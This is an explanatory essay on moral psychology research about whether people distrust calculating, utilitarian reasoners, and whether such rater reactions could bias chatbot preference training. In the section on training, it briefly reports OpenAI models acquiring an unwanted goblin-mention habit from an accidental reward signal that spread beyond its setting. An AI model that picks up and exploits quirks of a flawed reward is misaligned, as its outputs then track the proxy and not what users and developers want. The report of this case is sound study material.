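# Do people see purely cognitive reasoners as morally deficient, and does that bias AI evaluation?

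## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Psychologists have often found that people see someone willing to sacrifice one life to save several as capable but cold, and as less moral than someone who refuses. This may matter for chatbots, because companies ask people to compare chatbot answers and then train the chatbots toward the preferred ones. If those people rate answers lower for sounding calculating, chatbots might learn to give fewer calculating verdicts, or to give the same verdicts more sympathetically. Whether this happens depends on several separate facts, which are easy to confuse when described with everyday words such as "cold" and "utilitarian".

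### One dilemma, four answers

In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person would save several others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. A bystander on a footbridge can push a stranger over the edge. The stranger would die, but his body would stop the trolley. Here are four possible replies to whether the bystander should push.

| Verdict | Detached style | Visible concern |
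|---|---|---|
| Push | "One death is a smaller loss than five. The bystander should push." | "It's a horrible thing to do to him, and I'd never get over it. But I can't let five people die. Push." |
| Don't push | "Killing a person as a means is impermissible. The number saved does not change that. The bystander should not push." | "I feel sick for the five on the track. But he's a human being, and I couldn't use him like that. Don't push." |

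The verdict is the decision to push or not. Tone is how the speaker expresses it. The replies in the left-hand column have a detached style: they are analytic and emotionally neutral, whichever verdict they defend. Process is how the speaker reached the decision. Readers can't be sure of the process from the table, because someone may agonize for a week and then write two flat sentences. Source is whether the reader believes a human or an AI produced the reply. An experimenter could attribute any of the four replies to a doctor or a chatbot without changing the wording.

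Suppose people trust a speaker who coolly recommends pushing less than one who tearfully refuses. They may distrust unemotional reasoning, or they may distrust anyone who would push a man off a bridge, whatever the speaker's tone. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to keep the verdict the same and change only the tone, or only what participants learn about how the speaker reached it. The cool refusal is especially informative because a general distrust of detached reasoners should lower trust in that speaker too.

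Many experiments told participants little more than a person's decision, and participants inferred how the person had reached it. Rom (2017), in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, describes six experiments that she ran with Alexa Weiss and Paul Conway. In one, 121 Americans read about a man named Brad and his answer to a dilemma in which smothering a crying baby would save a group of townspeople. They read nothing about how Brad thinks, then rated how much feelings and logical reasoning had each driven his decision. Participants rated the role of feelings about three points lower on a seven-point scale, and the role of logic about three points higher, when Brad accepted the killing than when he refused.

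That inference goes further than the evidence allows. As Rom points out, if a dilemma sets feeling against calculation, the verdict shows only which had the stronger influence. A person who accepts the harm may have felt strongly about it but given more weight to the calculation.

Tone can also affect how people judge someone who has given no verdict. In *The Stranger Effect*, participants watched people who seemed to be reacting to pleasant, neutral or upsetting pictures. Participants rated people who showed flat emotion more negatively than those who reacted normally, and inferred that the flat responders did not share their moral values. They gave even harsher ratings to people whose emotion clashed with the picture. Participants were judging displays of emotion rather than written arguments, so we would need separate evidence to apply these findings to a chatbot's prose.

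### What "utilitarian" covers

A utilitarian judgment picks the option with the best overall outcome, even if it breaks a moral rule. A deontological judgment follows a duty or prohibition, such as the rule against killing, even when breaking it would give a better outcome. Both labels describe an answer, so someone who would push the stranger has made a utilitarian judgment even if they have never heard of utilitarianism or reject most of it.

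Utilitarianism as a whole requires far more of people. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, divide it into instrumental harm, which means harming someone for a greater good, and impartial beneficence, which means giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of family, friends or compatriots. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has separate items for each. Respondents say how far they agree that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bombing that would kill hundreds (instrumental harm), and that a person must give up a leg if nothing else would save someone's life in an emergency (impartial beneficence). Both items are reprinted in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*.

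Agreement with one part closely tracks agreement with the other among moral philosophers, but does not predict it among ordinary people. Sacrificial dilemmas mainly measure willingness to harm, so Kahane and colleagues say that research built on them has covered only half of the subject. Studies of distrust have the same limit. A participant who distrusts Brad is reacting to someone who accepts a killing, and might feel differently about someone who gives a third of her salary to strangers abroad, even though she may also have decided by calculation.

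Neither definition requires a lack of emotion. Defenders of utilitarianism have often contrasted their own logic with other people's gut feelings, and an influential line of psychological research similarly tied utilitarian judgments to effortful reasoning and deontological ones to emotion. But the philosophical history could suggest the reverse, since Immanuel Kant, the central figure in deontological ethics, grounded duty in reason, while utilitarians built their theory on happiness. Rom thought it possible that ordinary people would see the refuser as the rational one, but they did not.

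### How someone can seem clever but morally lacking

Most research on social perception uses at least two scales to describe how people judge each other. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call them warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere, trustworthy and moral someone's intentions seem, and competence is how able they seem to carry those intentions out. Someone can rate high on one and low on the other, as in "brilliant but heartless", and warmth then usually counts for more in the overall impression. High competence can make low warmth worse, since a capable enemy is more dangerous than a bungling one. In a 1946 experiment that Fiske and colleagues recount, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people saw an intelligent person as wise if he described the person as warm, and as sly if he described the person as cold.

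Answers to dilemmas produce this split. In Rom's first experiment, 100 Americans rated Brad after reading his answers to three sacrificial dilemmas. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, used the same rating items with 210 Chinese students and a partly different set of dilemmas. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Trait | US: refused harm | US: accepted harm | China: refused harm | China: accepted harm |
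|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5.45 | 4.50 | 4.91 | 3.79 |
| Competence | 4.86 | 5.49 | 4.07 | 4.65 |
| Morality | 5.80 | 4.70 | 4.78 | 3.57 |

The results point in the same direction, but the strength of the moral judgment varies. The Americans still rated the man who accepted harm above the midpoint of the morality scale, so "less moral" describes their view better than "immoral". When Rom repeated the comparison with new American participants, the morality gap shrank to about half a point and narrowly missed statistical significance. Among German students, the gap was more than two points.

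Rom's data only partly support the idea that a person who accepts harm seems less moral because he seems unfeeling. In the American sample that rated Brad's feelings and logic, his apparent lack of feeling helped explain why he seemed less warm, and it was linked to his morality rating only through that lower warmth. In the German sample, inferred feeling did not explain the morality gap, nearly all of which remained after controlling for it. The same people gave these ratings minutes apart, and morality was measured with a single question, so the statistical links between the ratings cannot establish the cause. Still, they are evidence against reading every low morality score as a reaction to coldness.

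Warmth and morality may not be quite the same thing. Fiske and colleagues treat morality as part of warmth. *Moral Character in Person Perception* reviews later work that separates them and finds that, when the two conflict, moral character matters more to the impression people form. On that view, a gruff person can still be good, and a rater who calls an answer "cold" isn't necessarily calling it morally wrong.

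A different pair of dimensions describes what kind of mind people think something has. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analyzed 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot. Ratings of eighteen mental capacities fell into two groups: agency, which included planning, self-control, memory and thought, and experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and joy. Respondents gave God high agency and low experience. According to a summary in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, people give robots moderate agency and low experience.

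Respondents' ratings of a character's capacity for morality correlated with agency, as did their ratings of planning and thought and their views on who deserves punishment for causing a death. Experience correlated with reluctance to harm the character, which concerns its claim to protection. The survey results therefore do not support the inference that a cold reasoner, with agency but no experience, is seen as lacking morals. To get from "this machine feels nothing" to "this machine judges badly", an observer needs a separate belief, which many people may hold, that judging well what may be done to a victim requires being able to feel for the victim.

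### From a rating to a chatbot's character

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model that a developer has trained to predict text. Chatbot tuning then turns it into an assistant. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the base model to imitate good example answers. Raters then choose the better of two answers to the same question. Records of such choices, or of scores, are called preference data. No one can write an exact formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use raters' choices as a substitute, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a "proxy signal".

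Next the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on those records. Given an answer, it produces a score that predicts how highly raters would value it. Finally, the assistant produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this adjustment as making preferred answers more probable and disfavored ones less probable.

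A record of raters' choices doesn't include their reasons. One rater may reject the unemotional recommendation to push because she thinks pushing is murder, and another because the reply sounds impersonal, but the data would show the same choice for both.

Developers also shape chatbots in ways that don't rely on individual raters. In one method, described in TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, and then another model, also trained on those principles, picks the better of two answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, publishes its principles in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues hope for a character that includes "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with". If Claude sounds warm, one explanation is that its developer wanted it to, so a warm chatbot is weak evidence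 that raters punished cold ones.

For rater distrust to bias a chatbot, three links have to hold:

1. Raters react against a detached style, and do so when the verdict stays the same.
2. The reaction enters the preference data, so that detached answers lose comparisons they would otherwise win.
3. Training carries the pattern into model character, the stable values, manner and habits of judgment that the tuned model shows across conversations.

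Each can fail while the others hold. Participants who call Brad cold in a psychology experiment may follow an accuracy rubric and ignore coldness when they work as raters. They may find an answer cold and still choose it because it also seems competent. A pattern in the data may be too weak for the reward model to learn, or the developer may train against it.

The training link has at least one well-documented parallel. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that had accidentally favored creature metaphors in the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that it removed the signal and filtered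 the training data, but that a newer model, GPT-5.5, had already started training and showed the habit too. Evidently, a small reward for a quirk of style can affect a model's responses well beyond the setting in which it was given. The case did not involve moral judgment or, as far as OpenAI's explanation goes, distrust by raters.

### When a reaction counts as a bias

Even if all three links held, some of the resulting differences in ratings would not be bias. A rater who marks down both recommendations to push may have a moral objection to pushing, and may be right. Another may favor the sympathetic replies because they would be better for a distressed user, and a developer might reasonably want to follow that judgment about manner.

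Inferences about character are harder to classify. *Person-Centered Morality* argues that people judge individuals more than acts, and focus on whatever in an act seems most informative about the person. Verdicts do carry some of this information. Kahane and colleagues found that people more willing to accept instrumental harm tended to score lower on empathic concern and higher on psychopathic traits within the normal range. Observers evidently also pay attention to what a killing is for. Rom gave participants versions of the dilemmas in which the harm achieved much less, such as poisoning a gang leader to reduce car theft instead of murder. Brad's warmth rating for accepting the harm fell from 4.57 to 3.26, and he lost his advantage in competence.

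The reaction becomes a bias when raters give a cue more weight than it deserves as evidence for what they are judging. For example, a rater asked whether an argument is sound might score a detached version lower than a sympathetic one, even though both give the same verdict and reasons. Tone has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, so it should not have affected the score. Raters can make a similar mistake by applying a rule of thumb about people to machines. A flat tone may hint at indifference in a person, but a chatbot may sound flat only because it was instructed to be concise. The same low score can therefore be an error if the form asks about the quality of the moral reasoning, and a good answer if it asks which reply the rater would rather receive.

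## Trust after a trolley dilemma

Rom's participants risked nothing by calling Brad cold, so their ratings don't show whether people would treat such a man differently. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) ran five sets of online experiments for *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, in which they told Americans how another person had answered a sacrificial dilemma. Participants then rated that person's character and, in most of the experiments, decided how much money to entrust to them.

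### The footbridge and the trust game

The first experiments used the footbridge case, with a man named Adam as the bystander. Participants read answers from two judges, whom the researchers described as earlier survey-takers. One judge said that Adam should push, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other said that he should not, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants knew only each judge's verdict and one-line rationale.

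The 195 participants in the first experiment rated the judge who refused the sacrifice as more moral and more trustworthy, by about 1.1 standard deviations on each scale. This measure, called d, compares the gap with the spread of ratings. Psychologists usually treat a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Everett and colleagues then had new participants play a trust game, which works as follows:

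1. The participant receives some money, here 30 cents, and chooses how much of it to send to the judge.
2. The researchers multiply whatever the participant sends.
3. The judge decides how much of the enlarged sum to return, and may keep it all.

Suppose the researchers double the money sent, as they did in a later version. A participant who sends 20 of her 30 cents keeps 10, and the judge receives 40. If the judge returns half, the participant ends up with 30 cents again. She gains if the judge returns more than half, and is left with 10 cents if the judge returns nothing. The amount she sends is therefore a rough measure of trust, though a kind person might send money without expecting any back.

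With hypothetical money, participants sent the refuser 63 percent of their 30 cents and the utilitarian judge 40 percent. Each participant had seen both judges side by side, which may have hinted that the researchers expected a difference. Everett and colleagues ran the game again with real payments and showed each participant only one judge. Participants sent 59 percent to the refuser and 40 percent to the utilitarian judge, but the effect size fell from 0.73 to 0.46. In their own larger replication, it fell to 0.31, while the effect size for moral ratings was 1.42. People evidently thought much less of the utilitarian judge's morals, but this only modestly affected how much money they sent. People who rate chatbot answers also give opinions with nothing at stake, so the effect on moral ratings may be more relevant to AI evaluation.

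### Which sacrifices lose trust

Participants might have disliked a judge simply for condoning the violence of pushing a man off a bridge, so Everett and colleagues replaced the push with a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. The refuser still received more money, but the gap was about half as large as in the matching footbridge experiment.

The gap disappeared in the switch dilemma, in which Adam can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one worker. The worker's death is a side effect, since diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas on the footbridge the stranger's body is what stops the trolley. Everett and colleagues take this to mean that people distrust a person who would use someone else as a mere means.

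In their last dilemma, a badly injured soldier is caught in an enemy trap. His leader, Harry, can't free him, and enemy troops will torture him to death if they find him alive. The soldier begs Harry not to leave him to that fate, and Harry must decide whether to stab him in the heart.

| Dilemma | Participants who favored the sacrifice | Sent to judge who refused | Sent to judge who favored it | Effect size (d) |
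|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 27% | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 28% | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor | 39% | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch | 73% | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Soldier | 75% | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

Everett and colleagues used the soldier's case to test which kind of deontologist people trust. The judge who refused gave the same reason as on the footbridge, that killing is just wrong. The researchers call this view "categorical" and describe it as a much simplified version of Kant's ethics. They call the judge who favored the killing "contractualist". In contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, right and wrong depend on what people could fairly agree to as equals, so what the soldier himself wants carries weight. Participants trusted the contractualist with more money, but they rated the categorical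 judge as more moral (d = 0.47).

This comparison was flawed because the supposed contractualist had said that killing someone is acceptable "if it reduces their suffering", which a utilitarian could also say. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier explicitly asked either to die or to live. The judge appealed to reducing overall suffering, to the wrongness of killing, or to the commander's duty to respect the soldier's wishes. Judges whose verdict matched the soldier's request seemed more moral and trustworthy, and received more money.

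Among judges who respected the soldier's wishes, the rationale made no detectable difference to trust or to the money sent, and the difference in moral ratings narrowly missed significance. When the soldier asked to die, for example, participants trusted a judge who cited overall suffering about as much as one who cited duty. The groups were small enough to hide a modest effect. Still, if people disliked utilitarian reasoning in general, they should have disliked it here too.

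### When the judge admits that it was hard

A person can reach the utilitarian verdict reluctantly. In another experiment, 292 people considered a judge who had found the decision either "very difficult" or "very easy". Everett and colleagues reasoned that an easy decision to sacrifice someone suggests the judge feels little pull from the rule against killing, while a difficult one suggests he feels that pull and has overridden it. If people look for that pull when deciding whom to trust, they should trust a utilitarian judge more when he admits the decision was difficult.

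Participants rated the reluctant utilitarian judge as more moral than the untroubled one (d = 0.55) and ranked him higher among four possible partners for the game, which narrowed the refusers' lead. But the gain in rated trustworthiness was smaller and not statistically significant, and there was no sign that difficulty narrowed the gap in the money participants sent. Everett and colleagues could not tell whether the game was too noisy a measure or people's opinions had changed more than their behavior.

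Admitting that the decision was difficult did not make people trust the refuser more. If anything, the averages leaned toward less trust, perhaps because hesitating before refusing to kill seemed slightly suspicious. Admitting difficulty therefore doesn't seem to make every speaker more appealing, but it did help when the verdict alone might have made the speaker look indifferent to the victim.

This experiment is the closest in the 2016 paper to the question about detached reasoning, because the verdict stayed the same while participants learned something different about how the judge had reached it. The result gives some support to the first step in the argument, that raters react to more than the verdict. But the judge only reported that the decision was difficult, and the experiment didn't test a more emotional version of his explanation.

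### Are refusers actually more trustworthy?

Bostyn and Roets (2017) repeated the basic test in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, and participants again trusted refusers more. FORRT's curators list the replication as successful in their online atlas of replications, under the entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*.

The 2016 experiments measured only how trustworthy people seemed. To test whether that impression was correct, researchers must also have people who answered a dilemma decide how much money to return. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be...* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bostyn and Roets did this with hypothetical money. In the trust game, refusers were no more trustworthy than people who accepted the sacrifice. In a public goods game, where four players decide how much to contribute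 to a shared pot, refusers cooperated more, as others expected.

Capraro and colleagues used real money and the trapdoor dilemma. Refusers returned 33.2 percent of the money and utilitarian responders 34.4 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. But only 72 people decided how much to return, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The evidence that people trusted refusers more is also weaker than it looks. When participants met a refuser, 69.2 percent sent their money, compared with 57.7 percent when they met a utilitarian judge. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2019) confirmed those percentages in *Correction*. With about 84 people in each group, however, a gap of that size would not be significant in an ordinary test, although the original paper reports that it was.

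These two papers provide no evidence that refusers deserve the extra trust people place in them to repay a stranger. But small sums sent to anonymous strangers may be a poor test of character, and other research compares the two groups' empathy and generosity more broadly.

### Friends, bosses and political leaders

All of these judges were deciding whether to harm someone. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiments to impartial beneficence. In one dilemma, a woman can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for flood victims. In another, a grandmother can pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to a health charity abroad. The utilitarian choice in both is to help the strangers, because there are more of them.

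In their largest experiment, 953 participants each read one dilemma about a woman named Amy, learned what another person thought she should do, and rated that person for several roles on scales from 1 to 7. The sacrificial dilemmas were the footbridge case and one in which Amy could inject lab assistants with unknown substances to find a vaccine.

| Role | Rejected the sacrifice | Endorsed the sacrifice | Put family first | Put strangers first |
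|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| Spouse | 5.28 | 4.04 | 5.25 | 4.55 |
| Boss | 4.98 | 4.13 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Political leader | 4.33 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.46 |

Participants rated people who endorsed the sacrifice lower for every role, especially close relationships. They also found people who put strangers first less appealing as friends or spouses, no different as bosses, and better as political leaders. The leadership advantage appeared in only two of the four experiments, so it seems less reliable than the damage to friendship.

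An earlier experiment in the same paper bears directly on whether people think calculating decision-makers are immoral. Participants thought that a woman who helped strangers was driven much more by "strategic, reasoned motives" than one who helped her family (4.81 against 3.18). They also saw her as less warm, but rated the two women as about equally moral (5.93 and 5.91). However, the question about motives combined being reasoned with being strategic, as Everett and colleagues later acknowledged.

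When asked separately about reason, participants saw the judge who endorsed the vaccine killings as driven by reason and the judge who refused as driven by emotion. They thought the two were equally altruistic but rated the judge who endorsed the killings as less moral. Seeming rational may have contributed to that lower rating, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of endorsing killing.

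Rom's participants rated the man who accepted harm as more competent. In two of the three 2018 experiments with sacrificial dilemmas, however, participants saw the refuser as more competent, and in the third there was no difference.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to ask about leaders and dilemmas that people were actually facing. Everett and Colombatto, with 35 co-authors, published the results in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). They collected answers from 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020. Three dilemmas concerned instrumental harm:

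- whether to give young people priority for scarce ventilators
- whether to consider reopening schools and the economy during a lockdown
- whether to make everyone carry a contact-tracing device

The other two concerned impartial beneficence. A leader could reserve protective equipment or a new medicine for the home country, or send it wherever people needed it most.

Participants rated how trustworthy a leader seemed and how likely they would be to take that leader's advice on other issues. In a separate task, they voted on who would control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing the winner could keep some of the money. In both the ratings and the votes, participants trusted leaders less for endorsing instrumental harm and more for endorsing impartial beneficence.

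Utilitarianism recommends both positions, so people were not reacting against the theory as such. They probably did not object to weighing outcomes in general either, since a leader who sends medicine to where it does the most good also weighs outcomes.

### Commitment and predictability

Everett and colleagues explain the preference for refusers through partner choice. People need partners to cooperate with, and do better with ones who keep their obligations. A strict utilitarian friend might steal your laptop, sell it and give the money to charity if that would do more good. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong whatever the consequences looks like a safer partner. If people have long preferred such partners, those with deontological intuitions would have gained more from cooperation, and the intuitions could have spread.

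This account fits the results for friends and spouses well, but the games less well. When the dilemma was about helping family or strangers, participants sent equal amounts to both kinds of judge, even though putting strangers first suggests weaker personal loyalty. And if refusing a sacrifice doesn't predict trustworthy behavior, people should eventually learn to ignore such refusals. Everett and colleagues reply that a single exchange between anonymous strangers is a poor way to measure loyalty, because these obligations hold between people who know each other. That is reasonable, but it also makes the trust game, which provided the main behavioral evidence for the theory, a poor test of it.

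Another possibility is that refusers, who never kill, are easier to predict than people who weigh the consequences each time. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin et al., 2021) found that people saw utilitarian decision-makers as less predictable and less moral than deontological ones. The moral preference for deontological decision-makers disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable.

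This explanation overlaps with partner choice, since a reliable partner is usually predictable. But it doesn't easily explain the trapped soldier case. The judge who said that killing is just wrong was following the simplest possible rule, yet participants sent him less money. They did rate him as more moral, so predictability may explain moral ratings better than it explains whom people trust with money.

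### Agreement with the participant

A simpler explanation is that people trust those who agree with them. In every row of the trust-game table, participants gave more money to the judge whose verdict most of them shared, although the difference in the switch dilemma was not significant.

Everett and colleagues considered and rejected the explanation that agreement is all that matters in 2016. In the footbridge dilemma, participants who would refuse the sacrifice strongly preferred a person who also refused, but participants who would push usually showed no preference. If agreement were all that mattered, they should have preferred the person who would push. The researchers suggested that participants prefer both people like themselves and deontologists, and that these preferences reinforce each other in participants who would refuse but cancel out in those who would push.

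The researchers also cited the soldier who asked to die. Most participants thought Harry should grant the request, yet, according to the researchers, a judge who refused still seemed more moral than one who agreed. But the researchers compared a judge who would not kill a soldier who wanted to die with a judge who would kill a soldier who wanted to live. That comparison can't show how people who approve of a mercy killing regard someone who supports it.

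Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, tested agreement much more thoroughly. A scientific journal accepted their plan before they collected any data. In their dilemma, gas is leaking into a room of patients at a military hospital. A doctor can have it vented into another room, where it will harm a single soldier. The researchers wrote 32 versions by changing five features:

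- whether causing the harm required an action or a failure to act
- whether there were three patients or ten
- whether the gas was deadly or only painful
- whether the doctor used the soldier as a means
- whether the doctor had caused the leak

Each participant first played a trust game with a partner they knew nothing about, which showed how much they trusted people in general. They then played eight more games, four with partners who had supposedly accepted the sacrifice and four with partners who had refused. After each decision about trust, they gave their own answer to the dilemma.

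Trust depended far more on whether the partner shared the participant's view than on anything else. Out of 10 credits, participants who favored the sacrifice gave about 2.7 more to a partner who agreed with them than to one who didn't. Those who opposed it gave about 1.5 more to a partner who also opposed it. Both groups trusted a partner who agreed with them more than an unknown partner, and an unknown partner more than one who disagreed. Most participants favored the sacrifice in this dilemma, so utilitarian partners received more trust overall.

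The features of the dilemma had small effects or none. Among participants who favored the sacrifice, the utilitarian partner's advantage shrank by about half a credit when it would save three people instead of ten. The utilitarian partner did slightly better when the gas was deadly. Using the soldier as a means made no difference, which seems to contradict Everett and colleagues' explanation of the switch dilemma. But the test was fairly weak. In the "means" version, the doctor tricked the soldier into turning on the ventilation that would poison him. The doctor needed the soldier's action but not his injury, whereas the trolley stops only because it hits the stranger.

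There are other reasons for caution. The researchers excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question that they later thought might have been confusing, though the main results were the same with everyone included. Participants also gave their own verdicts right after deciding how far to trust a partner, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The main experiment used only one scenario, in which most people favored the sacrifice, but a pilot study with 272 people found the same pattern in the footbridge dilemma, where most people oppose it. Bostyn and colleagues also say the pattern appears in all three of the 2018 experiments that used sacrificial dilemmas.

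Agreement still can't explain every result. In Everett and colleagues' larger footbridge replication, even participants who would push rated the refuser as more moral (d = 0.55), although they trusted the two judges with similar amounts of money. *When It Takes a Bad Person to Do the Right Thing* (Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum, 2013) reports similar splits between how people judge an act and how they judge the person who does it. Participants thought it was right to throw a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking, but thought worse of the character of someone who did it. They also approved of a hospital administrator's decision to buy needed equipment instead of paying for a child's expensive operation, but saw him as lacking in empathy.

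If people who rate AI answers mostly reward agreement, utilitarian answers will score poorly on the footbridge dilemma and well on questions where most raters favor the better outcome. If raters also mark down answers they agree with because they think those answers reflect badly on the speaker's character, the preference data will include a penalty unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### What the judges' words leave open

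In most of these experiments, the two judges differed in both verdict and rationale. Bostyn and colleagues varied the verdict but included no rationale. Only the experiment on difficulty and parts of the soldier experiment kept the verdict the same and varied something else about the judge. None of the researchers varied tone separately. The judges were all presented as human and wrote in short, plain sentences.

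In the footbridge dilemma, people trusted the judge who wrote, "Killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences." This is close to the kind of cool refusal people would distrust if they distrusted detached reasoners in general, so an unemotional sentence was evidently not enough to make someone seem untrustworthy. But no participant compared that judge with one who refused in visible distress, so a warmer refusal might have won even more trust.

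Small differences in wording may also have affected the results. In the first sacrificial-dilemma experiments of 2018, the refuser acknowledged that killing would save more lives, but the utilitarian judge mentioned no reason against killing. The gap in moral ratings for the vaccine dilemma was 1.49 standard deviations. In a later experiment, Everett and colleagues removed the refuser's acknowledgment, so that neither judge mentioned the opposing consideration, and the gap was 0.74. The experiments had different participants, so the change in wording may not be the cause. Still, the smaller gap suggests that part of the apparent distrust of utilitarian verdicts could be a reaction to a judge who seems not to have noticed what is wrong with killing someone. A chatbot could easily acknowledge the victim without changing its recommendation or sounding more emotional.

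## When the decision is the same: speed, calculation and emotion

Suppose you are moving house and ask a colleague to lend you some cardboard boxes. You might feel differently about her if she pauses awkwardly before agreeing than if she agrees at once, even though you get the boxes either way. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* uses this example to explain why psychologists study how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. Most of the trolley experiments couldn't separate the two, because judges who gave different verdicts also gave different reasons. Other researchers have kept the decision the same and changed only how quickly, carefully or emotionally someone made it.

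### Helping without checking the cost

People often help without first working out whether it is worth their while. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) proposed that they do so partly because it makes them look trustworthy. In one experiment, people could find out what helping would cost them before they decided. In another, the researchers showed everyone the cost and timed their decisions. Observers trusted helpers more if they had not looked up the cost or had decided quickly, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy. People also looked up the cost less often, and decided faster, when they knew others could see how they were deciding.

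Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with about 2,600 British participants, after a journal had accepted their plan. Their game worked as follows:

1. The helper learns about an earlier trust game. One player handed over 10 pence, which the researchers tripled, and the other player kept all 30 pence.
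2. The helper has 10 pence and can spend some of it to give 15 pence to the player who lost out. She knows only that this will cost her between nothing and 10 pence. She may look up the exact cost, which is always 5 pence, before deciding.
3. An observer with 10 pence decides how much to entrust to the helper. The researchers triple that amount, and the helper decides what share to return.

The players in the earlier game did not exist, but the helpers and observers were real people who received real money. Some observers could see only whether the helper had helped. Others could also see whether she had looked up the cost, and they chose separate amounts for a helper who had looked and one who had not.

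Someone who helps without looking has in effect agreed to pay up to the full 10 pence. Someone who looks first might have refused at a higher price, so an observer has some reason to wonder whether she will help when keeping the money is tempting. Helpers seem to have understood this, since 78 percent looked up the cost when observers couldn't see how they decided, compared with 69 percent when observers could.

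But observers barely reacted to whether a helper had looked. They sent 63.4 percent of their money to helpers who had not looked and 60.6 percent to those who had, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation that was not statistically significant. Among observers who answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly, the gap was twice as large and just reached significance. A Bayesian analysis of the full sample also gave weak support for a difference. The evidence that helpers who hadn't looked deserved more trust was much clearer, since they returned 48.7 percent of the money, compared with 43.5 percent for those who had looked.

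Another attempt to repeat the 2016 work failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues retested 26 online experiments, with one central finding from each paper. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists the retest of Jordan and colleagues' finding as a failure. Together with Engeler and Raihani's result, this failure suggests that any penalty for checking the cost is small, though it doesn't overturn Jordan and colleagues' other findings. The utilitarian verdict in Everett and colleagues' footbridge experiments had a clearly larger effect on the money people sent, but the games differed enough to make the comparison rough.

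These results are also hard to apply to moral reasoning because a helper who looks up the cost is calculating what she stands to lose, whereas a utilitarian calculates what everyone stands to gain. In another experiment, Engeler and Raihani tested something closer to the utilitarian's calculation. Helpers knew that they would pay 5 pence, and before deciding they could look up how much the other player would receive, which could be anything from 1 to 30 pence. They also ran versions in which people could pay to take money away from the player who had kept everything.

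| What the person did | What they could look up first | Sent if they did not look | Sent if they looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Cost to themselves | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Helped | Benefit to the recipient | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Punished | Cost to themselves | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| Punished | Harm to the person punished | 45.5% | 48.5% |

None of these differences was significant in the full sample. Observers trusted people who checked how much good they would do before giving about as much as people who gave without checking. For punishment, average ratings slightly favored those who had checked. Engeler and Raihani had expected observers to approve of people who considered the harm before inflicting it, but they found no clear evidence of this.

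Quick, unreflective gestures also may not always be more honest. In three experiments by the LEVYNA research team, more than 2,200 participants could signal that they intended to cooperate. Under time pressure, costly signals separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had longer to think, cooperators were more likely to choose cheap signals, and those signals predicted later cooperation more reliably.

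### What a quick decision seems to reveal

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, found that a thief who didn't hesitate seemed worse than one who deliberated, so speed doesn't simply make people look good. They told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found cash-filled wallets in a grocery store's parking lot. Justin decided quickly, and Nate only after "long and careful deliberation". Some participants learned that both men handed the wallets in to customer service, and others that both kept the money.

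Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men were honest and the worse character when both stole. Critcher and colleagues compare such a decision to a tug-of-war between a person's good and bad motives. It ends quickly when one side is much stronger and takes longer when the two are nearly equal. A slow decision therefore implies that an honest man was tempted, or that a thief had some scruples.

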